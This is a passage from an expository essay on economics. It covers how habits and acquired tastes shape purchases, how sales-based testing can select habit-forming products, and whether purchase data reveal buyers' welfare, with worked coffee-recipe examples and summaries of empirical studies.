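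Kaestner and Callison worked out which smokers should respond most to a tax if smokers consider their future health and addiction, then examined 38 state tax increases of more than 50 cents. As they predicted, people with a stronger preference for the present responded more, and smokers seemed less addicted after a tax increase. But people's rating of their own health made no difference, and high-income smokers responded more than low-income ones, the opposite of the prediction. They conclude that the results generally support foresight, which seems fair, though much doubt remains. Foresight may also vary among smokers. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* found much more short-sighted behaviour among younger and less educated people.

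The standard test for rational addiction can produce false positives. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), Auld and Grootendorst applied it to total national consumption of everyday foods, and it classed milk, eggs and oranges as addictive. Their simulations showed that the test tends to find addiction whenever consumption changes slowly from one period to the next, or when even a small part of the variation in prices is a response to demand. The same test finds addiction to low-fat milk in the purchases of individual households. Economists have since proposed a simpler equation that relates consumption only to the previous period. In simulated and real data, it separates rational addiction from mere persistence.

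### Two markets with the same repeat purchases

Purchase records can appear to show a habit that doesn't exist, whether or not buyers think ahead. For example, two towns might each have 1,000 coffee buyers.

In the first town, nobody has a habit. Of its 1,000 people, 500 love the coffee and have a 90% chance of buying a can in any week, whatever they did the week before. The other 500 don't care for it and have a 10% chance. In a typical week, 450 of the first group and 50 of the second buy a can. Of these 500 buyers, 410 (82%) buy again the next week, 405 from the first group and 5 from the second. Of the 500 people who didn't buy, only 90 (18%) buy the next week.

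In the second town everyone has the same tastes, but buying is habit-forming. A person who bought last week has an 82% chance of buying this week, and a person who didn't has an 18% chance. Half the town buys in any given week, just as in the first town. A company that compares each week with the one before will see the same numbers in both towns.

Economists call the effect in the second town *state dependence*, meaning that a person's past purchases affect present ones. In the first town, the past purchases only reveal who likes coffee. Records covering more weeks can help to tell the two apart. This table shows the chance of buying this week, given the previous two:

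| Purchases in the past two weeks | Lasting differences | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Both weeks | 89% | 82% |
| Last week only | 50% | 82% |
| The week before only | 50% | 18% |
| Neither week | 11% | 18% |

If buyers have lasting differences but no habits, only the number of past purchases, not their order, helps predict the next one. A habit that fades makes recent purchases more informative, but other things can too. Someone who has a house guest for a month, or whose office has moved next door to a coffee shop, will buy more for several weeks and then perhaps stop, without having formed a habit. Real markets probably contain both lasting differences and habits, which makes the pattern harder to interpret.

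A better approach is to find something that changed people's past purchases for reasons unrelated to their tastes. A temporary price cut may do this, and any extra buying that continues after it ends is a sign of state dependence. But shops choose when to cut prices. If they discount coffee just before the weather turns cold, purchases would stay high afterwards even without state dependence.

Assigning the discount at random solves that problem. Suppose the company sends vouchers to a random half of each town, which raises the share of recipients who buy coffee from 50% to 70% for one week. In the first town, that share returns to 50% the next week. In the second, it falls to 63%, 58% and 55% over the next three weeks, while the share among people without vouchers stays at 50%. How quickly the gap closes also shows how fast the habit fades.

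Voucher results can still be misleading if the product keeps for a long time. People may stock up and then buy less for a month, as Californians did with cigarettes, which would hide a habit or look like satiation. Measuring consumption as well as purchases helps. A lasting increase in purchases shows that past purchases had an effect, but not that they changed people's tastes, because some people may have used the voucher to find out that they already liked the coffee. Laboratory trials of food exposure similarly randomize what people eat, but mostly measure ratings rather than later purchases.

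### What people take with them when they move

Few companies publish ten-year experiments, but researchers can get similar evidence from people who move to a new region. These people find the same shops and prices as their new neighbours but have a different past. Suppose a coffee brand has 70% of the market in one state and 30% in another. If only present surroundings mattered, people who moved from the first state to the second would buy the brand 30% of the time as soon as they arrived. If they buy it 46% of the time, the move has closed 24 points of the 40-point gap, and the other 16 points, or 40% of the gap, come from something they brought with them.

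Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The evolution of brand preferences*, applied this idea to packaged goods in the United States, using data on what buyers bought and where they had lived. They found that brand preferences last a long time and explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares. Their calculations suggest that these preferences make it hard for new brands to enter a market and can help explain why early brands keep their lead.

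The evidence for lasting effects is strong here, because people born in one state are unlikely to share an inborn taste for its leading brand. But a person who grew up where a brand was dominant also saw more advertisements for it and more of it in other people's kitchens. The comparison shows that past surroundings matter, and eating or drinking the product is only one part of them.

David Atkin's *The Caloric Costs of Culture* (2013) applied the same approach to whole diets in India. It compared families who had moved between states with neighbours in the same village or city block, using surveys of 245,334 households from 1983 and 1987–88. For the same spending on food, migrant families got 1.6% fewer calories, because they kept buying their home state's foods even where those were expensive. The gap was 7% when both husband and wife had migrated to a place where their home state's usual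 foods were poor value. In that group, 58% of households had inadequate diets by India's official calorie standard, and Atkin estimates that the share would have been 47% if they had shared their neighbours' tastes.

People who migrate may differ from people who stay, so Atkin also compared wives who had crossed a state border when they married with wives who had moved to a new village within their own state. The calorie gap was similar. If the gap arose because migrants didn't know the local foods or how to cook them, it should shrink with education and with years since the move, but he found no sign of either. Women usually cook in these households, so the gap should also be larger when only the wife is a migrant than when only the husband is. He found the reverse, perhaps because husbands have more say over what the family eats.

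This is persuasive evidence that tastes outlast the conditions in which people acquired them, even for families who are short of food. It doesn't show that past eating created those tastes, since parents could pass on a preference for rice as part of a religion or a regional identity. In an earlier paper, *Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India* (2012), Atkin investigated the origins of regional tastes. In 1987–88, households in West Bengal spent 48% of their food budget on rice and 5% on wheat, while those in Rajasthan spent 1% on rice and 30% on wheat, although prices were similar.

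Atkin estimated how much of each Indian region's spending on each food was not explained by prices, household spending and other characteristics, and treated this remainder as the region's taste for that food. He then compared tastes with earlier prices across five rounds of surveys between 1983 and 2005. People had less taste for foods that had been expensive in their region in the past, as we would expect if eating a food strengthens the taste for it. Current prices made no difference once he accounted for past ones, which suggests that his measure of taste didn't just reflect current prices.

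The effect is modest and slow. Atkin writes that doubling the price of a staple food lowers the share of the budget spent on it a decade later by 3 to 5 percent. His coefficients are for the logarithm of the price, so an exact doubling implies a fall of about 2 to 3 percentage points in the food's share of spending on staples. Prices from the previous survey round, about five years earlier, had no clear effect on tastes for staples. Atkin assumes that people form their tastes in childhood, and cites evidence that a mother's diet during pregnancy affects what her child later likes. Regional averages can't confirm that tastes form in childhood, because they would look much the same if adults' tastes changed gradually.

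### How sellers affect what buyers learn

Past purchases can also affect present ones through preference discovery, and what people discover depends on which things they try together. In the model by Della Lena and colleagues, a consumer compares the enjoyment she expected with the enjoyment she got. She then divides the difference among the ingredients according to how often she has had them separately and together.

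Suppose a woman's true taste is 3 for coffee and 3 for sweetness, but she estimates them at 1 and 4. So far she has had each once alone and both once together. She expects a can of sweet coffee to give her 5, but it gives her 6. She can't tell which ingredient made it better than she expected, so under the model's updating rule she raises both estimates by 0.2. Her estimate for coffee rises to 1.2, which is closer to the truth, but her estimate for sweetness, which was already too high, rises to 4.2.

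She would have learned more from black coffee, which would have improved both estimates. If she expects 1 and gets 3, she raises her estimate for coffee to 1.8. She also lowers her estimate for sweetness to 3.6, because she realizes that coffee accounted for some of the pleasure she had credited to sugar.

A seller can slow this learning without knowing anyone's mistakes. Della Lena and colleagues prove that the most reliable way is to keep offering the combinations people already have most often, since they learn little from one more can of the usual mixture. A recommendation system that favours popular products can have this effect without anyone intending it. A seller can speed up learning, at least for the next purchase, by breaking up familiar combinations, for instance by offering more coffee with less sugar.

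Bundles can also help people discover products they like. Many people bought Microsoft Office for the word processor and came to value the spreadsheet because it was in the same package. In the model, a monopolist that knows the customer's tastes and mistakes and cares enough about future profit protects her mistake if the product she overrates can earn more than any product would if she valued it correctly. If a product she underrates could earn more, the monopolist helps her discover it.

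These results assume that people remember everything they have consumed and update their estimates as a statistician would, which people don't fully do. They are also proofs about a model, without an experiment to measure the size of the effects among real shoppers. But they complicate the voucher test. If the company sends this woman a voucher for sweet coffee, she may well buy more of it for months, partly because she now overrates sweetness even more. Her purchases would look like those of someone with a growing habit stock, even though her true tastes hadn't changed. The company could check for this by giving some customers the coffee and sugar separately and seeing whether they go back to the sweet version.

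## What an optimizer scored on sales selects when buying builds habits

When a company keeps whatever sells best, its buyers' habits affect what it keeps. The size of this effect depends on how long the company runs its tests and who takes part.

### Three recipes and the length of the test

Suppose a company tests three new coffee recipes, A, B and C. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. In week $t$, counting from zero, each buyer buys

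$$q(t) = v + hS(t), \qquad S(0) = 0, \qquad S(t+1) = 0.75\,S(t) + q(t)$$

cans, where $v$ is the recipe's initial appeal, $S$ is the habit stock that economists use, and $h$ is the effect of that stock on purchases. A quarter of the stock fades each week.

- Recipe A has $v = 10$ and $h = 0$, so it always sells 10 cans.
- Recipe B has $v = 8$ and $h = 0.1$, so buyers like it less at first but form a habit.
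- Recipe C has $v = 12$ and $h = -0.1$, so buyers tire of it.

For B, the stock follows $S(t+1) = 0.85\,S(t) + 8$ and levels off at 53.3. Putting this into the equation for purchases gives

$$q_B(t) = 13.33 - 5.33 \times 0.85^t$$

B sells 8 cans in the first week, 8.8 in the second and 9.5 in the third, and it overtakes A in the fourth with just over 10. C starts at 12, falls below A in the same week and settles near 8.6. A company that adds up sales over the whole test gets these results:

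| Length of test | A | B | C | Best seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 8 | 12 | C |
| 4 weeks | 40 | 36.3 | 42.3 | C |
| 6 weeks | 60 | 57.9 | 60.5 | C |
| 7 weeks | 70 | 69.2 | 69.3 | A |
| 8 weeks | 80 | 80.8 | 78.1 | B |
| 26 weeks | 260 | 311.6 | 232.7 | B |

The longer the test runs, the more it favours recipes that build a habit over recipes that sell on novelty. Recipe A is the only one that doesn't change what its buyers want, and it wins only if the test lasts exactly seven weeks.

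In a one-week test on new buyers, the habit stock is zero, so the score is simply $v$. In a very long test, the stock settles at four times weekly sales, and weekly sales approach

$$\frac{v}{1-4h}$$

An $h$ of 0.1 therefore raises long-run sales by two thirds. A recipe with that $h$ would eventually outsell A even with an initial appeal only slightly above 6. Over many rounds of long tests, the company could end up with a coffee that newcomers like much less than the one it started with.

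Nobody at the company has to intend this or know what $h$ is. Developers could change the recipe at random, with some changes raising $h$ and others lowering it. As long as the company keeps the version with the highest total, changes that raise $h$ will survive more often than changes that lower it. The company doesn't need a model of the buyer, because the sales figures already reflect buyers' habits.

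Online platforms have published more about test lengths than food companies have. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that tests typically last between three days and three months. Most of the experts did not think it common for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

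So a reversal like the one from C to B may be rare. But two months is a short time for some habits, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence on longer periods is scarce, partly because long experiments are expensive. The long experiments that exist aren't typical, since teams tend to end tests early when the effects are very large.

They also list exceptions. Facebook stopped, for a random group of users, demoting clickbait and similar content in its ranking. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years, much like buyers of C. According to *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, worse search results can likewise make people search more at first and abandon the search engine later. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, people spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent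 more than the comparison group. This looks like B, although people may simply have learned that the notifications were worth opening.

Some experimenters discard the first part of a test so that novelty can wear off. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI language models, calls this a standard approach. But it can favour products that build habits. If the coffee company counts only the fourth week, C loses, but B beats A by a fraction of a can.

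### The same test on regular buyers

Suppose the company has sold B for a year and then tests it against A for one week, using people who have been drinking B all along. Their stock is about 53.3, so those offered B buy $8 + 0.1 \times 53.3 = 13.3$ cans, while those offered A buy 10. This reverses the result of the one-week test with new buyers, who bought 10 cans of A and 8 of B, even though the recipes are the same.

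B wins the one-week test if more than 37.5% of a mixed sample of new and regular buyers are regulars. Regulars could easily be overrepresented. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short online experiments tend to include too many highly active users, and a shop test will likewise include more of the frequent visitors.

A short test on regulars can also favor further increases in habit. If the company changes B slightly and its drinkers keep their habit, raising $h$ from 0.10 to 0.11 adds half a can per buyer in the first week. A short horizon therefore prevents selection for habit only if the buyers are new. A completely different recipe starts without the drinkers' existing habit, so a short test on regulars favors the product they are used to, even over a more habit-forming one. A recipe with $v = 9$ and $h = 0.1$ would eventually sell 15 cans a week, more than B, but it would lose the test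 because it would sell only 9 in its first week.

*Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers* reports three field experiments with a mail-order catalogue of durable goods, in which deeper discounts increased later purchases by first-time customers but reduced them among established ones. Habitual consumption is unlikely to explain this, because the goods were durable. Established customers may have bought early what they would have bought anyway, while new customers may have found that they liked the catalogue. Whatever the reason, a company that tested only one group would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. *When Both Sides Adapt* describes a related problem with AI models. If people have learned not to use them for a task because earlier models did it badly, a test may not show that a new model does it well.

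### When habit gives a seller less of an advantage

In the example, each buyer gets one recipe for weeks, which is possible in an experiment but not in most shops. If A and B are on the same shelf at the same price, a newcomer will probably prefer A and never drink enough B to form a habit. B's maker has to get people past the first few weeks, perhaps with advertising or a discount. Competitors can also copy B. That would reduce the profit its maker earns from the habit, but it wouldn't necessarily protect buyers, because they would have more habit-forming coffees to choose from.

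The habit may also attach to canned coffee in general. Drinking B eventually adds 5.3 cans to a person's weekly purchases. If B gets only a quarter of these and rivals get the rest, B settles at about 9.3 cans a week and never sells as much as A. If the whole habit carried over to A, people used to B would buy 15.3 cans of A, and A would win the test again.

A company with most of the market gets most of the later sales from the habits it creates. When Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) wrote *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, two companies made about 70% of American cigarettes. Companies could also share the benefit of these habits by coordinating. *Public Policy and Market Competition* (2010) examined cigarette prices after the industry's 1998 settlement with American states and couldn't reject the hypothesis that companies were colluding on a long-run pricing strategy. This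 is weak evidence of collusion, since a test can fail to reject a false hypothesis.

Buyers who foresee a habit they don't want may refuse the first can. Smoking among pregnant women fell before cigarette taxes took effect, which suggests that some people look ahead. But foresight can also raise B's sales, because someone who expects to enjoy the acquired taste has an extra reason to start.

With an initial appeal of 8, B needs an $h$ above 0.05 to catch A at all, and there may be no change to a coffee recipe that has so large an effect. Six months of sweeter food didn't measurably change people's liking for sweetness, so $h$ could be close to zero for many ingredients. Long tests would then mostly select for initial appeal. An ingredient that does build a habit may lower $v$ by putting off beginners, as strong menthol does. Purchases also can't grow indefinitely, because a person can drink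 only so much coffee.

### Low prices first, higher prices later

A seller can lower B's price to keep people drinking it through the weeks when it is less appealing. If someone drinks one extra can of B today, they buy 0.1 more cans next week, 0.085 more the week after and so on, which adds up to two thirds of a can. An extra can of A doesn't change later sales, and an extra can of C reduces them by nearly 0.3 cans. Free samples of B could therefore pay for themselves even if the people who take them already know the taste.

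Becker and colleagues worked out how this affects the price a monopolist should charge in a model with two periods. In simplified form, the best introductory price $p_1$ satisfies

$$p_1\left(1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) = c - g$$

where $c$ is the cost of making one unit, $g$ is the later profit from selling one more unit now, and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which present sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a can costs $1 to make and $\varepsilon$ is 3. Without a habit, $g$ is zero and the best price is $1.50. If later cans of B each earn 50 cents, then $g$ is about 33 cents and the best introductory price is $1, so the company earns nothing on the first cans. With a stronger habit it would sell them at a loss.

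Becker and colleagues suggest that this is why cigarette companies used to give away cigarettes on college campuses. They also use it to explain why cigarette prices rose sharply in 1982, before a federal tax increase widely expected for 1983. The tax would make later sales less profitable, so companies had less reason to keep prices low to attract future smokers. Another economist, Jeffrey Harris, thought the coming tax had given companies an occasion to coordinate a price rise. Either or both explanations could be right.

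The contract a seller offers depends on whether buyers foresee the habit. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) models a company that sets a fixed fee and the prices of a first and a second unit in advance. If buyers foresee how their tastes will change, the company charges what each unit costs to make and makes its profit from the fee. If they don't, it sells the first unit below cost and the second above cost, a pattern known as "bargain then rip-off". The pattern persists under perfect competition, though with a lower fee. Some mobile phone contracts have a similar structure.

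In Triviza's model, only some naive buyers lose out. The company can exploit those for whom the harm of addiction outweighs the added pleasure, because they overvalue the contract when they sign it. Naive buyers who come to enjoy the good more than they expected undervalue the contract, so the company can't charge them the full value of what they get.

For ordinary groceries, the evidence for charging more once a habit has formed is weaker. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) estimated that American households' attachment to their usual brands of orange juice and margarine was worth 15–60% of the purchase price. A seller with loyal customers can raise prices, but it also has a reason to cut them to win customers who will then be loyal. In simulations of competition based on these estimates, the second effect was stronger, so prices were lower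 than they would have been without loyalty. The result held even when the simulated attachment was several times stronger.

Food companies may not plan far enough ahead for elaborate pricing. Che, Sudhir and Seetharaman (2007), in *Bounded rationality in pricing under state-dependent demand*, found that breakfast cereal prices fit a model in which manufacturers and retailers look only one period ahead, and they got similar results for ketchup. A model with no foresight was also a reasonable approximation. Choosing the best seller after a long test doesn't require such planning, so a company could select habit-forming recipes even if it barely considers habits when setting prices.

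New products tend to be cheap at first. *Intertemporal Pricing of New Products* compares two reasons for this, using yoghurt purchases before and after the brand Chobani entered the market. A low price can help people learn whether they like a new yoghurt, or it can build loyalty among those who buy it. Simulations suggest that loyalty was the stronger reason for Chobani to start low. This is an estimate of what would have been profitable and doesn't show what Chobani's managers intended.

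According to the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, cigarette companies offer discounts, often in convenience stores where young people are likely to shop, while raising list prices by about 15–20 cents a pack several times a year. This would make sense if the discounts attracted future regular smokers, but also if young people simply had less money and responded more to prices.

One drawback of a low introductory price is that people get used to paying it. Xu (2026) demonstrated this in *Reference-Dependent Pricing* with vending machines selling fresh food at 818 American locations. For three to six months, randomly chosen machines charged the usual prices, 3% more, or 6% more. Then some machines from each group charged the same discounted prices for two hours on Mondays and Tuesdays. Xu estimated that a 10% higher past price raised revenue during these discounts by 1–3%.

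The effect was clear in the first four weeks of discounts and undetectable in the next four. The earlier price increases had hardly changed total sales, so differences in habit stock probably don't explain the effect. The screens showed the old price crossed out beside the new one, which may have made the discount look better where the old price was higher. Xu replies that the effect faded even though the crossed-out prices stayed on the screens. So if B's maker starts with a low price, the habit this builds has to outweigh buyers' resistance to paying more later.

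### How a company could detect changed buyers

Xu's experiment gave groups different experiences and then treated them alike, a design Google had used years earlier to study how ads changed the people who saw them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain the method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They wanted to know whether seeing many poor ads made people less likely to click on ads, an effect they call *ads blindness*. They couldn't measure this reliably while the two groups were seeing different ads, because small changes in the effect of those ads could hide a gradual change in the users. So after about three months they showed both groups the same ads, and any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen before.

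The coffee company could give one group A and another group B for 25 weeks. In the following week, the A group would buy 10 cans of A and the B group would buy 13.2 cans of B, but this difference of 3.2 cans combines two effects. If the company instead gives both groups B for that week, the B group buys 13.2 cans and the A group buys 8. The difference in sales then splits into

$$13.2 - 10 = \underbrace{(8 - 10)}_{\text{recipe}} + \underbrace{(13.2 - 8)}_{\text{changed buyers}}$$

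New buyers buy 2 fewer cans of B than of A, but B's effect on regular drinkers adds 5.2 cans. If both groups got A in the final week, each would buy 10 cans, because in this example drinkers form a habit only for B. The company would then wrongly conclude that B had changed nobody.

The design gives no result until the treatment is over, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a second comparison. Each day they showed the new ads to a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the old ones, then compared that sample with people who had been seeing the new ads for weeks. The coffee company could do the same by giving B to a different few of A's buyers each week. The gap between these buyers and B's regulars would grow from 0 to 0.8 cans, then to 1.5, and eventually to 5.3. In ten experiments, Hohnhold and colleagues also observed changes that rose or fell quickly at first and then leveled off.

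Google's users clicked less after seeing poor ads and more after seeing good ones, so annoying them lost the company money. Partly because of these results, Google cut ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team describes the effect on both users and the business as positive. But if the coffee company made the same measurement, it would find that changing its buyers is profitable, and it might then look for recipes that change them more.

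Google also built a model that predicts long-run effects from short-term measurements, as Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) describe in *Focus on the Long-Term*. If the coffee company estimated $h$ from the first few weeks of purchases and scored recipes on predicted sales for the year, B could win a test much shorter than eight weeks.

Makers of packaged goods have run similar experiments with advertising. *A Summary of Fifty-Five In-Market Experimental Estimates* covers tests in which one group saw more television advertising for an established product than a matched group did. The extra advertising stopped after a year, and researchers followed both groups for two more years. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How and When Advertising Works*, Leonard Lodish, who led the work, concluded that an advertisement that works in the short term has a long-term effect about twice as large, and that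 one that doesn't work in the short term won't work later either. People may have kept buying because they remembered the advertisements or because they had got used to the product, and the experiments can't separate the two. Similarly, the coffee company couldn't use the Google design to find out whether B's drinkers had discovered a taste, acquired one or become dependent.

The company must also keep counting people who stop buying. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out that averages over active users can misrepresent a change that affects how many people stay. If 30% of the people given B stop buying it, the rest may still average 13.2 cans a week, but B then sells only 9.2 cans a week for each person who started, less than A.

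## Whether purchases show what is good for the buyer

Suppose that everyone keeps drinking recipe B and goes on buying about 13 cans a week, while A's drinkers buy 10. The coffee company could fairly ask what is wrong with that. Nobody forces its customers to buy anything, and they keep coming back for more. If it had to explain why these sales make B a good coffee for the people who drink it, its argument would need three premises:

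1. What people buy reveals what they prefer.
2. People are better off when they get what they prefer.
3. Their preferences exist independently of the product.

All three are roughly true of staplers. The last is false of Recipe B, because its drinkers would want less coffee if they had never tried the recipe. The other two also have problems, which limit what sales can show about any product.

### What a choice reveals

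In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on choices alone, without assuming anything about feelings that nobody can measure. He required only that choices be consistent. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, she must never buy the second when she could afford the first. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference.

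Suppose canned coffee costs $1 and a loaf of bread costs $2. In March, a woman spends $12 on 4 cans and 4 loaves. She could have had 8 cans and 2 loaves for the same money, so she has revealed that she prefers the basket with more bread. By September, coffee costs $1.50. She now buys 8 cans and 2 loaves for $16, although her old basket would have cost only $14. No fixed preference can explain both purchases. In general, if she buys basket $\mathbf{x}$ at prices $\mathbf{p}$ and a different basket $\mathbf{y}$ at prices $\mathbf{p}'$, the two choices conflict when

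$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{y} \le \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{p}'\cdot\mathbf{x} \le \mathbf{p}'\cdot\mathbf{y}$$

If coffee had instead fallen to 50 cents and she had only $8 to spend in September, there would be no conflict. The basket with more coffee would have cost $8, and she couldn't have afforded the old one at $10.

The axiom can therefore detect some changes in preference, but not their cause. The woman may have formed a habit, discovered that she likes coffee, or had a guest staying. An economist can also remove the conflict by treating her habit stock as part of each option, as Becker and Murphy did in their model of rational addiction.

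The best reason to rely on purchases rather than survey answers is that a woman who spends $16 gives up whatever else she could have bought with it, while answering a survey requires no such sacrifice. People can also be wrong about their own motives, like the cinema-goers who thought they ate popcorn for its taste.

The economist Amartya Sen argued against inferring people's preferences directly from their choices. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he discussed two prisoners who would each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did. If both stay silent out of a sense of obligation, an observer might infer that each cares more about the other's sentence than he really does. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen called this kind of motive *commitment*, which means doing something because you think it is right, even if you expect to be worse off. Someone might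 buy fair-trade coffee for this reason although she prefers the taste of another brand. Sen criticized economists for using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices, when these can all differ.

A purchase also depends on what else was available and at what price. If B is the only coffee at the station, buying it shows only that someone would rather have B than go without. The ultra-processed meals in Hall's 2019 trial were much cheaper than the unprocessed ones, so many people who buy such food might choose differently if the prices were equal. Samuelson's approach allows for this by comparing only baskets the buyer could afford, but companies that treat market share as a measure of approval usually don't account for price or availability.

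*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that revealed preferences mix people's values with impulses, social pressure and addiction, and offer no way to separate them. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships looks the same in the data whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others.

One response is to give up the claim that choices measure how well someone's life is going. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) do this in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They write that economists study revealed preference because choices are the data they have. A new theory inspired by psychology or brain research, they argue, adds something only if it predicts different choices, which economists can then test. For them, welfare analysis in economics takes people's preferences as given and uses them to evaluate institutions, and advising people to change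 their preferences is "a form of social activism".

*"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), disputes both parts of this. Share prices, for example, may swing because investors' tolerance for risk changes or because their expectations are mistaken. Prices alone can't distinguish these explanations, but surveys of investors' expectations might, and might then help predict prices. The post also argues that measuring welfare by choices is a moral judgement, as measuring it by happiness would be. It concedes that brain research had contributed little to economics in the ten years since the essay.

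Gul and Pesendorfer's position is consistent, but the coffee company can't use it to defend recipe B. If "better off" only means "got what she would choose", then saying that B's drinkers are better off just repeats the sales figures. A vending machine that always dropped the left-hand can would also satisfy Samuelson's axiom, so satisfying the axiom doesn't show that the chooser is better off in any other sense.

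### Paying to want less

Even if a purchase reveals a preference, satisfying that preference may not be good for the buyer. The usual argument that it is good is that adults know their own circumstances and live with the results, while anyone who overrules them may know less or have other motives. This argument supports a presumption more than a rule. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) thinks regulators should presume in favour of people's choices when these are informed and unbiased, but that evidence can override the presumption.

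One reason to doubt that purchases show what is good for the buyer is that a dependent buyer can get what she wants more often without having more pleasure. A defender of purchase data could reply that pleasure isn't everything, since people run marathons they don't enjoy, but those runners are usually glad to have the ambition, whereas most smokers say they want to quit.

Purchases can also fail to show what is good for the buyer when self-control is weak. The smoker in Gruber and Kőszegi's model plans not to smoke tomorrow and then does. Purchase data include the cigarettes but not the plan, even though both express a preference.

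Some people pay to weaken their own wants. Smokers buy nicotine patches and gum for this purpose, and millions of people now take GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy, which suppress appetite. Hristakeva, Liaukonyte and Feler studied how American households' food purchases change when someone starts one of these drugs. According to SciTechDaily's *Ozempic Is Shrinking More Than Waistlines*, they linked repeated surveys about the drugs to the purchase records of a panel of about 150,000 households, then compared households that started a drug with similar ones that didn't. Dairy Processing's *Research*, which covers an earlier draft, reports that they ran four rounds of surveys between October 2023 and July 2024, and that 2,623 of the 22,712 households in the sample had at least one user. The researchers tracked grocery spending from six months before the first dose to six months after.

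Households with a GLP-1 user cut their grocery spending by 5.3% within six months, and those with higher incomes cut it by 8.2%, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Human Progress' *GLP-1 Medication Adoption Is Changing Consumer Food Demand*. Their spending fell on most kinds of food, especially high-calorie processed foods. Spending on savoury snacks fell by 10.1%, while spending on yoghurt rose. Spending at fast-food and similar restaurants fell by about 8%, according to Particle News' *GLP-1 Drugs Are Changing What Households Buy, Study Finds*.

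According to CED Clinic's *The No-Hunger Games*, a medical practice's summary, grocery spending fell 4.0% in months 7 to 12 of use. About a third of users stopped taking the drug during the study, and their spending afterward was 1.9% below its original level, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Nobody assigned the drugs at random, and people may start a diet at the same time as a prescription. Comparing users' households with similar ones can't fully correct for that. Spending moved back towards its old level after people stopped taking the drug, which suggests that the drug was responsible, though some people may have given up the drug and the diet together. The figures also cover whole households, so the users' own eating may have changed by more than 5.3%. Purchase data also don't show whether users wanted snacks less, enjoyed them less, or felt full or sick.

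Purchases of GLP-1 drugs show that people will pay for something that makes them buy fewer snacks. They don't prove that these people disliked wanting snacks, since many take the drug to lose weight or treat diabetes and accept a smaller appetite as the means. A snack company that looked only at its own sales would conclude that these customers prefer its product less than they used to, without seeing that they had paid for the change. Whether customers stay on the drug doesn't settle how they felt about wanting snacks either, because its cost or side effects may lead them to stop even if they were glad to want less.

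### When a person's choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to evaluate welfare when a person's choices conflict. They treat her choices as the guide to her welfare, without trying to work out what she really prefers. Where her choices conflict, they leave open which option is better for her.

Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by the available options, $X$, and the *ancillary conditions*, $d$, which are circumstances that may affect what someone chooses but shouldn't affect how an outside planner evaluates the result. Examples are which option is the default and when the person has to decide. Option $x$ is *unambiguously chosen* over $y$, written $x\,P^*y$, if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. They prove that this relation has no cycles, so, for example, $x\,P^*y$, $y\,P^*z$ and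 $z\,P^*x$ can't all hold.

In Gruber and Kőszegi's smoking example, a cigarette again gives the smoker 5 units of pleasure, but let the later harm be $H$ units. A day ahead, she plans to smoke only if $H$ is less than 5. On the spot, she smokes if $0.6H$ is less than 5, or $H$ is less than about 8.3. If the harm is below 5, she chooses to smoke both times, so smoking is better for her by this criterion. If it is above 8.3, abstaining is better. Between the two, the criterion gives no answer, as in the earlier example, where the harm was 7.

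Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to get an answer by excluding some choices, such as those a person makes while confused or manipulated. An economist might exclude a choice made on the spot because temptation distorts it, or one made a day ahead because people can't properly appreciate a pleasure in advance. They write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Edelman and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of all such corrections, because someone has to decide which choices to exclude and can't base that decision on preferences. Their criticism seems right, though Bernheim and Rangel at least make the economist state the decision openly.

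Whether the criterion counts against recipe B depends on whether one classifies a habit as part of the outcome or as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel classify hunger as part of the outcome, since a meal is a different thing to a hungry person. To tell the two categories apart, they suggest imagining that a planner chooses for the buyer. A red car would still be red if the planner chose it, so its colour is part of the outcome. The time at which the buyer would have chosen would no longer matter, so it is an ancillary condition.

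By this test, being used to coffee is mostly like hunger, because the coffee tastes the same to her whoever buys it. In March she was choosing coffee for a beginner and in September for a regular drinker, so the two choices don't conflict. A craving that appears only when she walks past the kiosk would be an ancillary condition, because a planner doing her shopping wouldn't feel it. The criterion could therefore be a reason to discount sales that depend on cravings at the counter, but it treats a taste that B created like any other taste. Judging whether acquiring the taste was good for her would require comparing whole courses of life, which Bernheim and Rangel's framework permits. But a beginner and a regular drinker might rank those differently, and then there would again be no answer.

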